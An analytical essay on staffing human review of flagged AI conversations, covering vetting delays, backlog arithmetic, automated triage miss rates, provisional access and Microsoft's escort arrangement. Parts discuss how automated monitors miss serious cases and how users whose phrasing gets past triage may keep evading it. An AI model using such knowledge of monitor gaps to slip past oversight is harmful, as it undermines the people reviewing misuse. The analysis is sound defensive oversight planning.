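A company's review capacity is the number of flagged cases its authorized reviewers can decide in a given time. Vetting a reviewer takes time, as does getting a second person's approval to open a case, while flagged conversations keep arriving. If a new model suddenly produces many more flags, security requirements can keep the company from adding capacity for months.

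### The delay that security adds

The delay caused by security requirements is the time they add beyond what hiring would take anyway. Suppose a new reviewer has to give their current employer 30 days' notice and then needs 20 days of training. Without vetting, the reviewer would start reviewing on day 50. If vetting takes 90 days but overlaps with the notice period and with training on harmless examples, the reviewer starts on day 90, so vetting has added 40 days. A 30-day check would fit within the notice period and add no delay.

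Some candidates also fail vetting, so a company that vets only as many people as it needs will have too few reviewers and must wait through a second round.

Eligibility rules shrink the pool of potential reviewers before vetting starts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a non-citizen working for a US government contractor can see classified information only in rare cases, when the person has unusual skills that a government contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. An AI company with a similar rule would exclude many of the biologists it might want for its specialist review queue.

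The need for secure rooms and software can delay reviewers who have already passed vetting. Minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the US government on contractor security, describe shared systems that let small contractors and universities do secret work without building their own expensive facilities. US security rules for contractors generally forbid consultants to read classified information away from the hiring company's premises. An AI company that copied this rule would need a secure desk for every part-time specialist and would lose specialists who live too far away.

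Bans on outsourcing and remote work rule out the quickest ways to add reviewers. Two-person review continues to slow work after all the new reviewers have started, because each case occupies two people.

### How long governments take to vet people

AI companies generally can't get security clearances for their reviewers, but government figures show how long thorough vetting takes. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported these averages in 2026 for employees of US defense contractors:

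| Phase | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Deciding a case now takes longer than investigating it. Earlier figures looked much better partly because they left out the slowest tenth of cases, so comparing them with the new totals doesn't show how much the service has deteriorated. GAO also found the government's older timeliness data too unreliable for proper oversight, and Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* notes that 36 of the 42 statistics GAO sampled were wrong. Agencies told GAO that they had since corrected the calculation.

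The number of unfinished investigations at DCSA, the US clearance agency, rose during 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a figure of 121,000, while the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter. Some of the increase came from continuous vetting, which produces alerts that investigators have to follow up. Monitoring people who already have access can therefore take investigators' time away from vetting new people.

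Clearance requirements can make it hard for even a security agency to staff itself. In September 2026, CISA was trying to rebuild its workforce while about 250 prospective hires waited for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

AI may shorten the wait. DCSA says it has used AI to cut parts of background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described using AI for many small decisions that then go to a person. But contractors' cases spend more than half their time waiting for a final decision, so faster record checks alone would leave most of the delay.

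Britain aims to complete 85% of its two lower clearances, the Counter Terrorist Check and the Security Check, within 25 days, and 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. It began missing these targets in 2021. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that only 7% of Developed Vetting cases met the target in April 2022, and 15% of the lower clearances did that September. The National Audit Office also reported that departments could ask for faster treatment for no more than 3% of their requests.

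A recovery program began in 2023 and reached its final milestone in April 2024. In November 2025 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, that the service was meeting all its targets. It was still meeting them in April 2026, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Defence*, although the government does not publish detailed performance data. Any employer that planned in mid-2021 around a 25-day check would have faced long delays the following year without changing anything itself.

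### A backlog of 432,000 cases

The following example uses assumed numbers to show how vetting time creates a backlog. A company's filters flag 6,000 cases a day. Each case takes 15 minutes to review, and a reviewer has 360 minutes a day for casework, so each reviewer can handle 24 cases a day. The company therefore needs 250 reviewers at work every day, or 350 on staff if each works five days a week.

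Only 50 cleared reviewers are available each day. They decide 1,200 cases, and the other 4,800 join the backlog. By the time new reviewers start, the backlog reaches 144,000 cases if vetting adds 30 days and 432,000 if it adds 90. These delays are close to Britain's targets for its lower and higher clearances, respectively. If vetting added as long as the US average for a contractor's Secret clearance, the backlog would reach about 946,000.

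The backlog remains after the new reviewers start, because 250 people are only enough to keep up with new cases. If they review the oldest cases first, each new case waits 72 days behind a backlog of 432,000, or 24 days behind one of 144,000. After 24 days a reviewer might be able to interrupt a project that takes weeks, but after 72 days the user may have everything they wanted. Clearing the larger backlog within another 90 days would take 200 more reviewers, who would also need vetting.

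If 70% of candidates pass, the company has to vet about 357 people to build the whole team of 250, or about 286 to add the 200 it lacks. If it vetted only 200, it would gain 140 reviewers after 90 days and then wait another 90 days for most of the rest.

The table shows how the numbers change with two-person review and with automated triage, in which software removes 90% of the cases before anyone reads them. The company has 50 cleared reviewers a day throughout.

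| Method | Reviewers needed each day | Waiting after 30 days | Waiting after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per case | 250 | 144,000 | 432,000 |
| Two reviewers per case | 500 | 162,000 | 486,000 |
| Triage, then one reviewer | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Triage, then two reviewers | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If software triaged the cases first, the 50 people who have already passed vetting could handle all the remaining ones, even working in pairs. The company would avoid the delay entirely, provided the software rarely dismissed a case that mattered.

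### The error rate that triage must meet

The acceptable miss rate for triage software depends on how many serious cases there are. Suppose 6 of the 6,000 daily cases are serious, or about 180 a month, and the company will accept missing one a month. The software can then dismiss at most 1 serious case in 180, a miss rate of about 0.6%. At the 16% miss rate of OpenAI's reasoning monitor on hard examples, triage would dismiss about 29 serious cases a month.

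Proving that the software meets the stricter limit would be difficult. To be 95% confident, the company would have to run about 540 known serious cases through it without a miss. Few companies are likely to have that many real cases, and imitations written by red-teamers may be easier to recognize. Staff could also check a sample of dismissed cases, but if they read 1% of them, or 54 a day, they would have only about a one in four chance each month of finding any of those 29.

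The limit could be looser if each attacker triggered many flags, since the software would have several chances to catch that attacker. But a user whose phrasing gets past the software once will probably get past it again.

Using the software to sort the queue would be safer than letting it dismiss cases. The 50 reviewers could then read the 1,200 highest-ranked cases each day, twice as many as triage would have given them, and the rest would stay in the queue, where someone could still review them.

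Triage also changes how much each reviewer learns. If 25 reviewers handled the serious cases instead of 250, each would see about seven a month on average, rather than less than one. Far fewer people would pose an insider risk to the company, but each would pose a greater risk because they had seen more.

### Starting people before vetting ends

Governments often let people start work after a preliminary decision based on quick checks such as fingerprints. These took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. About 80% of people vetted by the US government can start before the final decision, although this estimate comes from incomplete data.

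The Code of Federal Regulations allows contractors temporary access to classified information only if there is no known adverse information about them. This access normally lasts no more than a year, and the government can withdraw it without an appeal. A temporary Secret clearance does not cover restricted nuclear weapons data.

A provisional reviewer may read many flagged cases before the final vetting decision. Suppose 200 reviewers start on day 24, the final decisions arrive on day 243, and 5% fail. Those 10 people will together have read about 53,000 flagged cases, including about 53 serious ones. Most would probably have failed over something like debt or drug use and would never misuse what they saw, but the company would have given them the access that vetting was meant to prevent.

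Employers also have to act on what vetting finds. In September 2026, an inspector general reported that dozens of US immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security disputed the suggestion that they had held national security positions for years without proper vetting. An AI company with a large backlog would be under similar pressure to keep a productive reviewer while it investigated a warning about them.

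Provisional reviewers could instead take ordinary cases, such as harassment and fraud, so that fully vetted staff could move to the weapons queue. The provisional reviewers would still see some dangerous cases that sorting missed, but not many.

### A reserve vetted in advance

A company could also vet more people than it currently needs. US government contractors may not do this with security clearances, because the Code of Federal Regulations forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". They can request an investigation before someone starts work, but only after the person has accepted a written offer, and the job must begin within 45 days of approval.

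These rules don't apply to a company's own background checks and reliability program, so an AI developer could use those to build a reserve of vetted reviewers. Moving someone who has already passed can be quick. The Performance Accountability Council reports that accepting a previously vetted person within the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) takes about two days. But an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can stop a contractor's employee from moving to a new program, according to ClearanceJobs.

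Members of the reserve could moderate ordinary content until the company called them up. If they had no access to the weapons queue before then, the reserve would not increase the number of people who could leak the queue's contents.

Turnover makes a reserve expensive to maintain. If half of its members leave within a year, a company that wants 200 at the end of that year has to start with 400, which means vetting about 570 candidates. Those who stay also need continuing checks while they wait.

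### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that for almost a decade Microsoft had used people with security clearances to supervise engineers without clearances on US defense systems. The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China.

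Defense officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the system. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that this would have made the move to cloud computing too expensive. He called hiring supervisors, known as digital escorts, "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort concept, said using escorts let Microsoft "go to market faster".

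When a system needed maintenance, an engineer in China took on the request and met an escort in the United States by video. The engineer sent commands, and the escort entered them into the government's system. The system held data ranked just below classified, some of which directly supported military operations.

Many escorts could not judge the commands they entered. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied about 50 of them, advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. One escort told ProPublica that people got the jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers", and that escorts "really can't tell" what the engineers intend. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not recognize a malicious program with a harmless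 name. He thought the damage would be limited, and said the escort at least provided a recording and a witness.

Microsoft replied that it followed government requirements, that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts received specific training. It also pointed to automated code checks and an internal review process called Lockbox. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical skills and trained them. Nair considered the remaining risk minimal, partly because the system logged activity. ProPublica did not establish that any escorted engineer had attacked the government, and noted that it would be difficult to know whether one had.

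Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but several former officials told ProPublica they had never heard of it. ProPublica later obtained a security plan Microsoft had submitted, which did not mention foreign engineers.

The arrangement changed quickly once it was public:

- **July 2025.** Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems, ProPublica reported.
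- **August 2025.** The department sent Microsoft a letter of concern over a "breach of trust", opened an investigation and required an outside audit. According to ProPublica, it left open whether engineers in other countries could continue under escort.
- **September 2025.** New rules limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Companies also had to log who was escorting whom and which commands they ran, as ProPublica reported.
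- **December 2025.** A new law barred anyone based in China and other adversarial countries from the department's cloud systems, according to ProPublica. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes the ban as covering citizens of such countries, which is a different test from where someone lives.

US guidance on maintenance in secure buildings already called for technically qualified escorts, but Microsoft's escorts often had clearances without the technical skill. An AI company could make the same mistake if it restricted its biology queue to people with clearances and then hired them without checking that they knew enough biology.

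In AI review, an escort could not stop an uncleared reviewer from remembering an answer, so the cleared person would have to read the transcript alone and put selected questions to an uncleared expert. This limits what the expert learns, but a cleared reader without training in biology may not know what to ask.

### Comparing slow review with early access

Strict access requirements lower the risk from reviewers, but they also slow review, which gives malicious users more time. The company in the example needs 200 more reviewers, and fully vetting them adds 90 days. It can wait until vetting is complete or give them provisional access immediately.

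If it waits and the existing 50 reviewers pick cases at random, they miss 4.8 of the 6 serious cases each day, or 432 over 90 days. If 1 in 1,000 of those leads to an attack that prompt review would have prevented, the expected number of attacks is 0.43. If software sorts the queue well enough that the reviewers see 90% of the serious cases, they miss only 54, and the expected number of attacks falls to 0.05.

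If the company doesn't wait, 200 people have access for three months before their vetting is complete. The last two rows of the table use annual chances of misuse per person of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

| Choice | Expected serious incidents in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Wait, cases read in random order | 0.43 |
| Wait, most suspicious cases read first | 0.05 |
| Provisional access, 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
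| Provisional access, 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |

On these assumptions, leaving an unsorted queue to grow is by far the worst choice. Sorting the queue helps about as much as adding reviewers with the higher chance of misuse, and it doesn't expose anyone new to the material.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 1,000 chance that an unread case leads to an attack, which nobody has measured. If blocking classifiers had already withheld the answers, that chance would be much lower and waiting would do less harm. The table also treats all incidents as equally harmful. A reviewer who sold a large collection of answers might do ten times as much damage as a user with one answer, which would make provisional access about as harmful as waiting with a sorted queue, even at 1 in 10,000. Infiltrators add to the risk of provisional access because they would copy what they could in the first week.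 A 1% chance that the 200 reviewers include an infiltrator adds another 0.01 incidents.

Provisional access may therefore make more sense for cyberattacks, which can happen quickly, than for biology, where a leak stays dangerous for much longer. A small team can handle a biology queue if software sorts it well, which gives the company another reason to wait for full vetting of biology reviewers.

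### Vetting before the capability arrives

A company that vetted reviewers before releasing a more dangerous model would not have to choose between these risks, but it would need to start early. Anthropic's rules for its most capable models took effect in June 2026. At the current average US processing time for contractors, a Secret clearance requested that day would have arrived in late December.

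The company might be wrong about when the dangerous capability will arrive, or whether it will. Suppose it vets 286 candidates at $1,000 each and pays 200 reviewers $50,000 each for six months with nothing to do. It loses about $10.3 million if the capability never appears. If the capability does appear and a serious incident would cost $1 billion, avoiding the 0.054 expected incidents from waiting with a sorted queue is worth about $54 million. Early vetting pays for itself if the capability has at least a 19% chance of arriving on time.

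If the reviewers have useful work in the meantime, the company risks only the $286,000 it spent on vetting, and a chance of about 0.5% is enough to justify that spending. Keeping reviewers idle is much harder to justify if provisional access would have been fairly safe. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, provisional access carries an expected loss of about $5 million, which is less than the cost of keeping the reserve idle.

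A wrong forecast also harms candidates. At a 70% pass rate, about 86 of the 286 would fail, and some would lose job offers or reveal private debts and illnesses for work that never existed. A company can reduce this harm by starting with moderators it already employs and letting those who fail keep their current jobs.
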